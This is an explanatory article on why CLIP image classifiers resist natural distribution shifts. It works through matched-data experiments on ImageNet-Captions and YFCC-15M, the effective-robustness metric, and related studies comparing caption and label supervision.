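# Why CLIP is robust: experiments that hold the images fixed and vary the loss, the captions and the prompts

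## What is being compared, and how is robustness measured?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a family of image-recognition models that OpenAI released in 2021. Each model has two neural networks, an image encoder that turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers) and a text encoder that turns text into a vector of the same length. OpenAI trained the two together on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying text, so that an image and its caption would get similar vectors. To classify a new image, a user names the possible classes in words, and the model picks the class whose text vector is most similar to the image's vector.

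Until then most image classifiers had learned from ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs, each labeled with one of 1,000 classes. These classifiers do well on ImageNet's held-out images but worse on new images of the same classes. Researchers call such a change in the test images a distribution shift. The shift is natural if it comes from how people collected or made the images, rather than from computed noise or a deliberate attack. A robust classifier loses little accuracy under a shift.

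The simplest case is ImageNetV2, a second ImageNet test set that researchers built in 2019 by closely following the original procedure. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) report in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* that most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points on it, while CLIP loses about 6. People do about equally well on both sets.

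A 6-point gain in robustness was large at the time. A year before CLIP, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that most techniques for making classifiers robust did not improve robustness to natural shifts. Training on far more data helped a little, in the best case reducing the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which introduced CLIP, then reported that the model closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and average accuracy on seven shifted test sets.

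CLIP's robustness advantage seems to be confined to natural shifts. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found an advantage on those shifts but generally not on the other tests in its benchmark. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) also found high robustness in CLIP-style models trained on other web collections, including LAION-400M and YFCC-15M, so the advantage does not depend on OpenAI's particular models.

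What makes the result hard to explain is that OpenAI changed several things at once. Fang and colleagues list five candidate causes:

- the number of training images, roughly 300 times as many as in ImageNet;
- the kind of images, which OpenAI gathered by searching for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 query terms;
- the use of text during training, in place of class labels;
- the use of text prompts at test time;
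- the contrastive loss, which compares each image with many alternatives in the same batch.

The design of the network matters less. Radford and colleagues trained CLIP models with two different image architectures and in several sizes, and all of them were robust. They did not determine the cause, but named the large, diverse dataset and the language supervision as possible explanations.

### Three ways to train an image encoder

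In supervised classification every training image $x$ has one label $y$ from a fixed list. The encoder turns $x$ into a vector $h$, the model holds one weight vector $w_k$ for each class $k$, and the score of class $k$ is the product $w_k \cdot h$. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss

$$\ell = -\log \frac{\exp(w_y \cdot h)}{\sum_k \exp(w_k \cdot h)},$$

which is close to zero when the right class has a much higher score than all the others.

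SimCLR, a common method of image-only self-supervision, needs no labels. It makes two altered copies of each image by random cropping, flipping, blurring and changes of colour, and trains the encoder to give the two copies similar vectors and copies of different images dissimilar ones. CLIP-style training does much the same with an image and its caption. Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues (2022), in *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?*, write both losses as one formula:

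$$\ell = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z, z_{+})/\tau)}{\sum_{n \in \mathcal{N} \cup \{z_{+}\}} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z, z_n)/\tau)}$$

Here $z$ is the image's vector and $z_+$ is the vector of its positive, the item that training should match to the image. The set $\mathcal{N}$ holds the negatives, drawn from the rest of the batch. The function sim is cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors), and the temperature $\tau$ sets how much small differences in similarity count. With $\tau$ at 0.07, roughly where CLIP's training starts, a caption whose similarity to the image is 0.1 higher than another's gets about four times the weight in the sum.

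SimCLR and CLIP differ in what they use as the positive for each image. SimCLR uses another altered copy of the same image, created anew each time the image comes up, while CLIP uses the image's caption, which is normally one fixed piece of text.

CLIP also applies the formula in both directions. A batch of $N$ pairs gives an $N \times N$ table of similarities, in which $N$ entries belong to true pairs and $N^2 - N$ to false ones. Half of the loss compares each image with all the captions, the other half compares each caption with all the images, and the final loss is their average. OpenAI used batches of 32,768 pairs. Radford and colleagues remark that each step therefore resembles a small classification task with 32,768 classes, each described in words and with a single example. On this reading, the CLIP loss is close to ordinary cross-entropy, except that caption vectors replace the class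 weights $w_k$ and the wrong answers change with every batch.

### From encoder to classifier

A contrastively trained encoder produces vectors, which must then be converted into class predictions. CLIP can do this without labelled examples. To build this zero-shot classifier, the user inserts each class name into a prompt template such as "a photo of a ...", and the text encoder turns each prompt into a vector. The model then assigns an image to the class whose prompt vector is most similar to the image's vector. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, matching the original ResNet-50, a standard network trained on all the labelled ImageNet photographs.

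The wording of the prompt has some effect on accuracy. Bare class names can be ambiguous (in ImageNet, "crane" names both a bird and a machine), and web captions are seldom a single word. Using the template above instead of bare names raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points, and averaging the text vectors of 80 templates added another 3.5 points.

To make a linear probe, the researcher freezes the encoder, runs labelled images through it and fits a linear classifier to the resulting vectors. CLIP's zero-shot classifier is also linear, with the prompt vectors as its weights. A probe and a zero-shot classifier that share a CLIP image encoder therefore differ only in where their weights come from. SimCLR has no text encoder to supply weights, so it needs labels of some sort before it can classify images.

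### Five shifted test sets

Fang and colleagues measure robustness on five test sets whose classes overlap with ImageNet's, and much of the later work uses the same five.

- ImageNetV2 is the close repeat of the original ImageNet test set, with small differences in the crowdsourcing.
- ImageNet-R contains renditions, such as paintings and sculptures, of 200 ImageNet classes.
- ImageNet-Sketch consists of black-and-white sketches of the ImageNet classes.
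- ObjectNet shows real objects against random backgrounds, at random rotations and from random viewpoints; 113 of its classes overlap with ImageNet.
- ImageNet-A holds unaltered photographs from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist, which its makers kept only if a ResNet-50 misclassified them.

The 75% figure is based on seven test sets, which are these five and two sets of video frames. If a test set covers only some of the ImageNet classes, Taori and colleagues compute ImageNet accuracy on the same classes so that the two numbers are comparable.

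The sets test different things. ImageNetV2 differs from ImageNet in ways that are hard to see, while ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch differ in obvious ways, and a model may do well on those two simply because its training images included drawings and paintings. Taori and colleagues raised this caveat in 2020 about models trained on a billion Instagram images. They did not know what share of those images were renditions. The caveat applies at least as strongly to CLIP.

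### Effective robustness

Comparing raw accuracies on a shifted test set would mostly reward models that are better at ImageNet. Comparing the size of the drop has its own trouble, since the usual drop varies with accuracy. Taori and colleagues' solution was to ask how far a model lies above the accuracy that ordinary models of the same ImageNet accuracy reach. They call this effective robustness and define it as

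$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)),$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is the accuracy of model $f$ on the reference test set (its in-distribution accuracy), $\mathrm{acc}_2$ its accuracy on the shifted set, and $\beta$ the baseline trend.

They fit $\beta$ separately for each shifted set, using only standard models: those trained on the usual ImageNet data without any measure to make them robust. There were 78 of these in the testbed. The fit starts by transforming both accuracies to the logit scale,

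$$\mathrm{logit}(a) = \log\frac{a}{1-a},$$

then puts a straight line through the transformed points, and finally converts the line's prediction back into an accuracy. The transformation stretches the ends of the scale, where a gain of one point represents more progress: going from 98% to 99% halves the errors, and going from 50% to 51% hardly changes them. It also makes the points fall closer to a line. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) compared scales on ImageNet models and obtained an $R^2$ (the share of variation that the line accounts for) of 0.984 with raw accuracies and 0.996 with logits. The probit scale, which uses the inverse of the normal distribution function instead, gave 0.995, so the choice between the two matters little.

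As an invented example, suppose the fitted line for a shifted test set is $\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_2) = \mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_1) - 0.6$. Model A scores 75% on ImageNet and 69% on the shifted set. The logit of 0.75 is 1.10, so the line predicts a logit of 0.50, or 62.2% accuracy, and A's effective robustness is +6.8 points. Model B scores 85% and 75%. The line predicts 75.7%, so B's effective robustness is −0.7 points. B is more accurate on both test sets, but only A does better on the shifted set than its ImageNet accuracy predicts.

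Some techniques raise effective robustness, $\rho$, while lowering accuracy on both the standard and the shifted test sets. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, which is the change in shifted accuracy when a technique is applied to a given model. On one set of video frames, models trained to resist adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but ResNet-50 models trained this way were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than a ResNet-50 without this training.

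The measure is only as reliable as the trend it is based on. For ImageNetV2 the trend is very tight, and *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reports an $R^2$ of 0.996 over 219 models. A single line fits ImageNet-A poorly because its makers selected images that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Models less accurate than that network score near chance on ImageNet-A, while among more accurate models the score rises steeply. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted two line segments, and Fang and colleagues left the dataset out of some of their plots. On other datasets there may be no trend. Miller and colleagues found that, on tissue slides from different hospitals, models with 95% in-distribution accuracy had shifted accuracy ranging from about 50% to 95%. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that the relation stays curved, even on the probit scale, in datasets with spurious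 correlations (features that go with a class only in the training data). Later work has also questioned using ImageNet as the reference test set and relying on trends fitted to models of low accuracy.

### Why the number of images drops out

One of the five candidates, training set size, can be ruled out before comparing losses. Taori and colleagues trained models on random fractions of ImageNet, from a half down to a thirty-second. Accuracy fell, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not change. Reducing the number of classes did not change it either. Miller and colleagues trained models on random subsets of 1% to 80% of the CIFAR-10 training data, which consists of small images in ten classes, and every model stayed on the trend line.

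A simple model from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), the ImageNetV2 paper, makes this less mysterious. Give each classifier a skill $s$ and each image a difficulty $t$, and let the chance of a correct answer be $\Phi(s - t)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the classifier's accuracy on that set is

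$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right).$$

On the probit scale, accuracy on the original test set is linear in $s$. A shifted test set has a different $\mu$ and $\sigma$, but its accuracy on that scale is also linear in $s$, so plotting the two accuracies against each other gives a straight line. Adding more training images of the same kind raises $s$, which moves the classifier up the line but cannot move it above the line.

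To leave the line, a model has to gain something that helps more on the shifted set than on the reference set. Miller and colleagues show how this could happen in a toy problem where a shift moves two Gaussian clouds of points in a random direction. They prove that linear classifiers fall close to one line if their weights are independent of that direction, and that the line's slope depends only on the shift. Training data from another source may contain information about the direction, in which case the proof no longer applies and the model can end up above the line.

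Fang and colleagues conclude that training set size affects CLIP's accuracy but does not cause its effective robustness. Taori and colleagues had themselves pointed out a gap in this argument: the experiments only used training sets smaller than ImageNet, whereas CLIP's was 300 times larger, and size might start to matter once accuracy on the reference set is nearly saturated. Results from the large models of 2020 partly address this gap. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images from a Google-internal collection had an effective robustness of −0.23 points on ImageNetV2, so quantity alone is not sufficient. Adding more images from the same source therefore looks like a poor explanation for CLIP's robustness. A bigger collection that also adds new kinds of image belongs under the second candidate.

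### What holding the images fixed can show

CLIP and the ImageNet models differ in all four remaining candidate explanations for CLIP's robustness: the kind of training images, the loss, the supervision and the classifier. To separate the images from the other three, researchers use a matched-data comparison, in which they train two models on the same images and vary the loss, the supervision or the classifier. If both models fall on the same trend, the factor that differed did not produce effective robustness in that setting. If one model lies above the other's trend, the images cannot be the reason.

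It is harder to tell which part of a difference in training caused a gap between two models. Santurkar and colleagues gave CLIP and SimCLR the same images, image network and random alterations, but counted four remaining mismatches. CLIP needs a text network for the caption, while SimCLR uses its image network for both views. CLIP's two encoders cannot share weights. CLIP's last layer is linear, while SimCLR's is a small network, and CLIP compares each image with half as many negatives. A gap between two such models is therefore the combined effect of language and the other changes that come with replacing a second view of the image with a caption.

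Holding the images fixed also hides any effect that captions have on which images enter the collection. Nobody outside OpenAI can run the comparison on CLIP's own training set, which is proprietary. Fang and colleagues used collections of under half a million and about 15 million images, and a null result at those sizes applies to CLIP's 400 million only if the trends continue to hold.

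## On the same ImageNet photographs, do captions beat labels?

Fang and colleagues built ImageNet-Captions, the smaller of the two collections they used, in 2022 for this comparison. It holds 463,622 photographs from the ImageNet training set, each with its ImageNet class label and the text that accompanied it on Flickr, the photo-sharing site. One model can therefore learn from the captions and another from the labels of the same photographs. The model trained on captions was much less accurate, but it was about as robust as label-trained models of equal accuracy.

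### Recovering the captions

The standard ImageNet training set, from 2012, has labels but no captions or source information. An earlier release, from autumn 2011, lists a web address for every image. Many of those addresses lead to Flickr, whose programming interface returns a photo's text. Fang and colleagues started from 14,197,122 addresses and kept the Flickr ones that belonged to the 1,000 classes of the 2012 set. That left 642,147 images in 999 classes, all but "teddy bear". They then used duplicate-detection software to discard images that were not in the 2012 training set.

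Finally, they removed profanity. Eighteen of the 835 rude expressions on a standard list, including "organ", "screw" and "sandbar", could occur innocently in captions of ImageNet objects, so people checked captions containing those by hand. A filter automatically deleted captions containing any of the other 817. This step removed 14,322 images, about 3% of the data.

A caption in the finished dataset can have a title, a description and a list of tags. The quality varies a lot. One photograph of a drake has the title "Reflected Duck", no description, and tags such as "lake", "water" and "bird". A photograph of a rocking chair has the title "SILENT ROCKER" and a description that begins "MOSE'S MOTHER HAS LEFT THE BUILDING". The median caption is 17 words long, and the longest is 4,924. About 90% of the captions are in English, and the rest are in more than a hundred languages.

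Fang and colleagues also checked how often the text contains the name of the image's class. The title contains it for 51.6% of images, the description for 28.9%, and the tags for 73.8%. The three fields combined contain it for 93.8%. Most captions therefore include the information in the label, along with other words that may or may not describe the picture.

The researchers wanted text from the original source because CLIP had learned from similar text. Generating captions with a model or filling in templates would have produced cleaner text.

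### One image encoder, two kinds of training

Both models use the same image encoder, the version of ResNet-50 that OpenAI used for CLIP. To train on captions, Fang and colleagues paired it with a text encoder and used CLIP's contrastive loss. To train on labels, they added a single linear layer to it and used cross-entropy. At test time, the caption-trained model works as a zero-shot classifier, and the label-trained model uses its linear layer.

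The training recipes differ in other ways too. The caption-trained model went through the data 32 times in batches of 1,024, using the AdamW optimiser. The label-trained model went through it 90 times in batches of 256, using stochastic gradient descent. That works out to about 14,500 weight updates for the first model and 163,000 for the second. Fang and colleagues attribute any differences between the models solely to the loss functions. That is a little too strong, because they compared two common ways of training on the same images rather than changing only the loss.

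Trained on all the images, the caption-trained model reached 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet and the label-trained model 48.7%. This 17-point gap complicates a comparison of their effective robustness, so Fang and colleagues also trained both kinds of model on smaller, class-balanced subsets. Accuracy fell as low as 10.8% for caption-trained models, with 30% of the images, and 12.9% for label-trained models, with 10% of them. On most of the shifted test sets, the two kinds of model follow roughly the same trend. Neither kind comes close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP models.

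### Comparing models of equal accuracy

The published accuracies allow a more exact comparison, which is not Fang and colleagues' own but simple arithmetic on their results. Label-trained models scored 29.3% on ImageNet with 30% of the images and 33.8% with 40%. The caption-trained model's 31.5% lies about halfway between them:

$$\frac{31.5 - 29.3}{33.8 - 29.3} \approx 0.49$$

On ImageNetV2 the same two label-trained models scored 23.1% and 27.6%. A label-trained model with 31.5% on ImageNet should therefore score about $23.1 + 0.49 \times 4.5 = 25.3\%$ on ImageNetV2. The caption-trained model scored 24.0%, which is 1.3 points less. Repeating this for every test set gives the following (accuracies in %, differences in percentage points):

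| Test set | Captions, all images | Labels, all images | Labels, interpolated | Captions minus interpolated labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 31.5 | 48.7 | 31.5 | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 24.0 | 40.0 | 25.3 | −1.3 |
| ImageNet-R | 10.9 | 21.6 | 11.9 | −1.0 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 2.7 | 10.8 | 4.1 | −1.4 |
| ObjectNet | 9.1 | 15.8 | 6.9 | +2.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 3.0 | 3.8 | 2.6 | +0.4 |

Captions do slightly worse than labels on three of the shifted sets and slightly better on two. Interpolating on the logit scale, in line with the definition of effective robustness, changes these figures by less than a tenth of a point.

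Two of the models have nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, so comparing them requires no interpolation. The model trained with captions on 60% of the images scored 23.0%, and the model trained with labels on 20% of them scored 22.8%. The caption-trained model was behind on ImageNetV2 (17.6% against 18.4%), ImageNet-R (8.0% against 8.3%) and ImageNet-Sketch (1.6% against 2.2%), and ahead on ObjectNet (6.6% against 4.4%). This is the same pattern as at higher accuracy, including the lead of about 2 points on ObjectNet.

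That narrow lead may not come from the captions, since differences of this size also arise between models trained without them. Fang and colleagues trained one smaller network, a ResNet-18, on the labels, and it reached 40.5% on ImageNet. By the same interpolation, it leads the label-trained ResNet-50 models by 2.0 points on ObjectNet, 1.8 on ImageNet-Sketch and 2.8 on ImageNet-R. Randomly cropping and flipping the training images also affects the test sets unequally. It raised the label-trained ResNet-50's accuracy by 5.6 points on ImageNet and 2.9 on ObjectNet but lowered it by 0.8 on ImageNet-R. The results have no error bars, so it is hard to conclude more than that the effect of captions is no larger than that of ordinary design choices.

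A benefit as large as CLIP's would be visible, at least on ImageNetV2, where OpenAI's CLIP loses about half as many points as ordinary models do. The interpolated label-trained model loses 6.2 points there, so halving the loss would put the caption-trained model about 3 points above it, but the caption-trained model is 1.3 points below.

### Does better text help?

If Flickr captions are poor teachers, perhaps better text would make the model more robust. Fang and colleagues tried several changes.

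The simplest experiment varied which fields went into the caption. Accuracy on ImageNet rose with more text, from 26.2% with titles alone to 27.8% with titles and descriptions and 31.5% with all three fields. Keeping only English captions, with a filter similar to one OpenAI had used, reduced the accuracy with all three fields to 26.5%. The filter kept 79% of the images, and it did no better than a random, class-balanced 80% of the unfiltered data, which gave 27.1%.

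The next experiment used the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP instead of an untrained one, while the image encoder still started from scratch. CLIP's robustness might come from the language in OpenAI's training data, which half a million Flickr captions could hardly reproduce. If so, a text encoder trained on 400 million captions should carry over some of that robustness. Effective robustness did not rise, although accuracy on ImageNet rose from 31.5% to 35.6% when the text encoder kept training with the rest of the model, and to 38.3% when its weights were frozen.

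The third change used the labels by adding a template such as "a photo of a drake" in front of each caption, which raised accuracy to 34.7%. The next table shows how far these three models are from the label-trained ResNet-50 models, calculated as before.

| Text used in training | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, OpenAI text encoder trained further | 35.6 | −0.9 | −0.6 | −1.3 | +2.2 |
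| Captions, OpenAI text encoder frozen | 38.3 | −0.7 | +0.3 | −1.2 | +1.7 |
| Template followed by caption | 34.7 | −1.2 | −3.0 | −2.0 | +1.5 |

The experiment with OpenAI's text encoder is good evidence that a better text encoder does not by itself make the image encoder robust. It is weaker evidence about language supervision in OpenAI's training as a whole, because the new image encoder was trained with OpenAI's text vectors only on ImageNet photographs and their Flickr captions, not on the far more varied pairs used to train OpenAI's image encoder.

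The most informative variant trains on templates alone, without captions, so each image's text is just its class name in a stock phrase. The model receives the same information as it would from a label, but still learns it through a text encoder and the contrastive loss. It reached 50.5% on ImageNet, slightly more than the 48.7% of ordinary label training, even though the contrastive loss penalizes some correct matches. With 999 classes and a batch of 1,024, each image shares its batch with an average of at least one other image of its class, and the loss treats that image's nearly identical text as a wrong answer.

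This splits the 17-point gap between captions and labels into two parts. Switching from ordinary label training to contrastive training on templates raises accuracy by 1.8 points, and then replacing the templates with captions, with the loss unchanged, lowers it by 19. The caption-trained model's low accuracy is therefore due to the text, not to the contrastive loss or the shorter training.

On the shifted test sets, the template-trained model did worse than the label-trained one despite its higher ImageNet accuracy. It scored 17.4% against 21.6% on ImageNet-R, 7.5% against 10.8% on ImageNet-Sketch, and 13.9% against 15.8% on ObjectNet. With stronger cropping and flipping, it again did better on ImageNet (59.0% against 54.3%) but worse on ImageNet-R (18.3% against 20.8%). Fang and colleagues conclude that templates do not increase robustness, and in their results robustness if anything fell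 slightly. The template-trained model also had no advantage on ObjectNet, so the advantage in the caption runs probably came from the captions rather than the contrastive loss.

### Captions in addition to labels

The experiments so far mostly replaced labels with captions. Fang and colleagues also tested using captions to supplement labels, on the full ImageNet training set, of which a little over a third has captions in their dataset. Their baseline, a CLIP-style model trained on templates for every image, reached 76.6% on ImageNet, close to the 77.15% of an ordinary ResNet-50. Adding the captioned pairs as extra training examples gave 76.8%, or 76.9% when the model also started from OpenAI's text encoder. Using the captions as an occasional alternative to the template gave 76.4%, and matching each image to both its template and its caption gave 76.0%. All four results are within a point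 of the baseline. Fang and colleagues did not regard the question as settled, and noted that language seemed to help somewhat when they trained only on the images that had captions.

*TextTeacher* (Nauen, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) takes up the same question with a different method. It trains an ordinary ImageNet classifier with cross-entropy on the labels and adds a second output layer that learns to predict a vector for each image's caption. A frozen text encoder computes the caption vectors beforehand, and the second layer learns to match them through a contrastive loss like CLIP's. The two tasks have comparable weight in the total loss, and the second layer is discarded after training.

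The captions came from a captioning model, and a language model then shortened them to about three words of tags. Using these tags raised ImageNet accuracy for all 15 networks that Nauen and colleagues tried, by 0.1 to 2.7 points. The ResNet-50 went from 78.3% to 79.1%. Fang and colleagues would have counted a gain of 0.8 points as no change, but this one is the average of three runs with a standard deviation of only 0.1 points.

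Nauen and colleagues also compared sources of text, using a small vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches). It reached 77.5% without text, 77.4% with the class label as text, and 78.3% with the machine-written captions. The gain seems to come from information in the captions that the label lacks. It was larger when labelled images were scarce, and with only 5% of ImageNet, the captions added 7.7 points.

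This qualifies the earlier null result on accuracy, since captions can help a little when used alongside labels. It does not overturn the result on robustness, because Nauen and colleagues measured ImageNet accuracy, transfer to other datasets and resistance to wrong labels, and a model can gain accuracy on ImageNet while only moving along the usual trend. Their captions also bring in outside knowledge, because the model that wrote them had learned from web images. They are therefore not quite a different description of the same data, as the captions in ImageNet-Captions are.

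### How far does the result reach?

The most obvious weakness of the ImageNet-Captions experiment is low accuracy. The caption-trained model got only 2.7% of ImageNet-Sketch and 3.0% of ImageNet-A right, and at that level a robust model and a fragile one would look much the same. ImageNetV2, where it scored 24.0%, is a fairer test, and the result there clearly does not favour captions.

Dataset size is harder to rule out as an explanation. OpenAI had about 860 times as many image-text pairs, and some benefits of language may appear only with more data. The smaller training runs show no clear sign of this. With 40% or more of the images, caption-trained models score 0.1 to 1.3 points lower on ImageNetV2 than label-trained models of equal ImageNet accuracy (again by interpolation), and the gap shows no steady trend as the training data increases. But these runs cover only a 2.5-fold range of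 dataset sizes, so they are weak evidence about what would happen with 860 times as much data. Almost all of them also use the same architecture.

A model cannot learn much about rocking chairs from text about Mose's mother. Captions that described the pictures well might have had a different effect, which this experiment cannot rule out. But CLIP also learned from web text, which is often no better, so Flickr captions are a reasonable choice for testing whether ordinary internet captions make a model robust.

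A more important limitation is that almost all the images in ImageNet-Captions are natural photographs, whereas CLIP's training set also contained drawings, paintings and much else. Captions such as "a sketch of a dog" might help a model learn that a sketched dog and a photographed dog are the same kind of thing, but they could do little in a dataset with almost no sketches. The experiment has to hold the images fixed, but with these images it has little chance of detecting this plausible benefit of language.

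Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, started from ImageNet-Captions and followed Fang and colleagues' recipe for the CLIP-style ResNet-50. They added images from DomainNet, which covers 345 classes in six styles: photographs, clip art, infographics, paintings, quick doodles and sketches. For each test, they left all or part of one style out of training and measured accuracy on 15 classes in that style.

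More varied training images improved recognition of both sketches and clip art. Kempf and colleagues kept the datasets at a comparable size. The CLIP-style model trained almost entirely on photographs recognised 19.5% of the test sketches. Adding the other styles, but still no DomainNet sketches, raised this to 30.1%. For clip art, accuracy rose from 20.3% to 27.4%. These results agree with Fang and colleagues' view that the images matter most.

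Kempf and colleagues then trained ordinary classifiers on the same mixtures, using labels instead of captions. These classifiers also improved as the images became more varied, but the CLIP-style models were consistently more robust. This seems to contradict the null result from ImageNet-Captions alone. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the richness of the captions may be the reason, and cite earlier work in support.

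Caption training's lead may also have other causes. DomainNet has no captions, so the researchers wrote some from templates, and about half of these mentioned the style of the image. The classifier's labels didn't include style. They were also coarser than the original ImageNet labels, because the two class lists had to be merged. ImageNet's more than one hundred dog breeds, for example, became simply "dog", while a Flickr caption might still mention the breed. The classifier was also trained with a learning rate ten times lower than in Fang and colleagues' experiment, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Caption training did better under these conditions, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the lead is due to language itself.

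Later comparisons don't all favour caption matching either. In *Caption supervision enables robust learners*, Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022) found that models trained with cross-entropy on class names taken from captions can be more robust than vision-language models trained on the same data.

Captions may add little when the images are all of one kind, but may help when the images vary in ways that the captions mention and the labels do not. This is a guess, but it fits both the null result on ImageNet-Captions and the advantage on the DomainNet mixtures. Fang and colleagues' other collection, about 15 million photographs from the web, is a better place to look, because CLIP-style models trained on it do show more effective robustness than ImageNet models.

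## Can a model without a text encoder match CLIP on web photographs?

YFCC-15M consists of 14,829,396 Flickr photographs with English titles or descriptions. It is a subset of the much larger Yahoo Flickr Creative Commons collection, and OpenAI included it in CLIP's training data. CLIP-style models trained on YFCC-15M alone lie above the ImageNet trend, so Fang and colleagues could run the ImageNet-Captions test in reverse. They trained a classifier, without a text encoder, on photographs that seem to produce robustness. The classifier came close to the CLIP-style model in accuracy and had similar effective robustness.

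### Turning captions into labels

Fang and colleagues used two models that Mu, Kirillov and colleagues (2021) had already trained on YFCC-15M for *SLIP*. The baseline was a model trained with CLIP's loss, and the new classifier started from a model trained with SimCLR, which uses only the images. Both models have the same image network, a ViT-B/16 vision transformer, and trained for 25 passes through the collection. The baseline is reasonably strong, because Mu and colleagues had adapted CLIP's training recipe to this smaller collection, which raised the zero-shot ImageNet accuracy of a ResNet-50 from OpenAI's 31.3% to 34.6%.

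The SimCLR model still needed labels, so Fang and colleagues made them with a text search. If a photograph's title or description contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class, or a synonym for it, they labeled the photograph with that class. For example, one caption mentions a church seen across the ruins of an abbey, so the label is "church". They discarded photographs that matched no class or more than one, which left 1,694,125 images, or 11.4% of the collection.

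These labels are spread very unevenly across the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The largest class has 280,351 images, about a sixth of the total, and the smallest non-empty class has one. Another 47 classes have none, including "tiger shark", "sea lion" and "bee eater". Fang and colleagues say that these classes did not appear in the captions. But many of the missing names contain the name of another class (tiger, lion, bee), so the rule against multiple matches probably removed some of these classes.

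The last step was fine-tuning, in which the SimCLR model continued training on the labelled photographs with ordinary cross-entropy. Fang and colleagues tried several versions:

| Starting point | Labels from | Sampling | Image alterations | Passes | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Class names | Class-balanced | Crop, flip, colour | 1 | 3.6 |
| Random weights | Class names | Class-balanced | Crop, flip, colour | 20 | 5.7 |
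| SimCLR | Class names | Random | Crop, flip, colour | 1 | 15.0 |
| SimCLR | Class names | Class-balanced | Crop, flip, colour | 1 | 32.1 |
| SimCLR | Names and synonyms | Class-balanced | Crop, flip, colour | 1 | 34.5 |
| SimCLR | Names and synonyms | Class-balanced | RandAugment (stronger) | 1 | 35.7 |

Most of the accuracy depends on the SimCLR stage: with everything else equal, starting from SimCLR instead of random weights raised accuracy from 3.6% to 32.1%. Sampling all classes equally also mattered a great deal, as expected when a sixth of the images belong to one class and the test set is balanced. Longer fine-tuning lowered accuracy, from 32.1% after one pass to 30.4% after two and 27.1% after five. Fang and colleagues suggest that the model was starting to fit wrong labels, since a caption can mention a church that the photograph doesn't show.

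### How close are the two models?

Fang and colleagues named the final classifier NoCLIP. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for the CLIP-style model. Part of the ImageNet gap comes from the 47 classes for which NoCLIP had no examples. It can classify almost none of those images correctly, so its accuracy on the other 953 classes must be about $35.7 / 0.953 = 37.5\%$.

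NoCLIP and the CLIP-style model have similar effective robustness on a plot of shifted accuracy against ImageNet accuracy. A rough calculation, not from Fang and colleagues, uses their label-trained ImageNet-Captions models as the baseline. The model with 33.8% accuracy on ImageNet averages 13.3% over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, and the one with 41.2% averages 17.0%. Interpolating between them gives an expected average of 14.3% for a model with NoCLIP's ImageNet accuracy and 15.4% for one with the CLIP-style model's.

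| Model trained on YFCC-15M | ImageNet (%) | Shifted average (%) | Expected from ImageNet-Captions labels (%) | Lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-style | 37.9 | 19.9 | 15.4 | +4.5 |
| NoCLIP | 35.7 | 18.8 | 14.3 | +4.5 |

If the published averages also include ImageNet-A, the leads become 7.0 and 6.8 points. The size of the lead is uncertain because the baselines are ResNet-50s rather than vision transformers, but this affects both models in the same way. NoCLIP appears to keep nearly all of CLIP's advantage.

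NoCLIP did nearly as well as the CLIP-style model with far less supervision. The CLIP-style model went through 14.8 million captioned images 25 times, for about 371 million image-caption pairs in total. NoCLIP went through 1.7 million labelled images once, which is about 220 times fewer examples. This strengthens the claim that a text encoder is unnecessary. However, the experiment cannot measure the effect of language precisely, because the type and the amount of supervision changed together.

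However, NoCLIP had its own advantage, because Fang and colleagues built its labels around the ImageNet classes and balanced them. The CLIP-style model learned from whatever the captions described and was given the list of classes only at test time. The comparison also uses only one pair of models with a single architecture, so a difference of half a point in effective robustness could easily be noise.

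### Is the contrastive loss responsible?

SimCLR's loss is contrastive too, so this kind of loss could be what made both YFCC models robust.

Fang and colleagues tested this with three image-only methods trained on ImageNet. SimCLRv2 is a later version of SimCLR. SimSiam also matches two altered copies of each image, but doesn't compare them with other images. SwAV sorts images into clusters and trains the network to predict one copy's cluster from the other copy. All three showed little or no effective robustness.

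SimCLR-type training thus goes with robustness on YFCC-15M and not on ImageNet. Together with the ImageNet-Captions result, this fills in a two-by-two design that Fang, Wortsman and colleagues, in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in CLIP*, the slides for the same work, use to present the experiments:

| Training images | Caption matching with a text encoder | Classification without a text encoder |
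|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Little or no effective robustness | The baseline trend |
| YFCC-15M | Effective robustness | Similar effective robustness |

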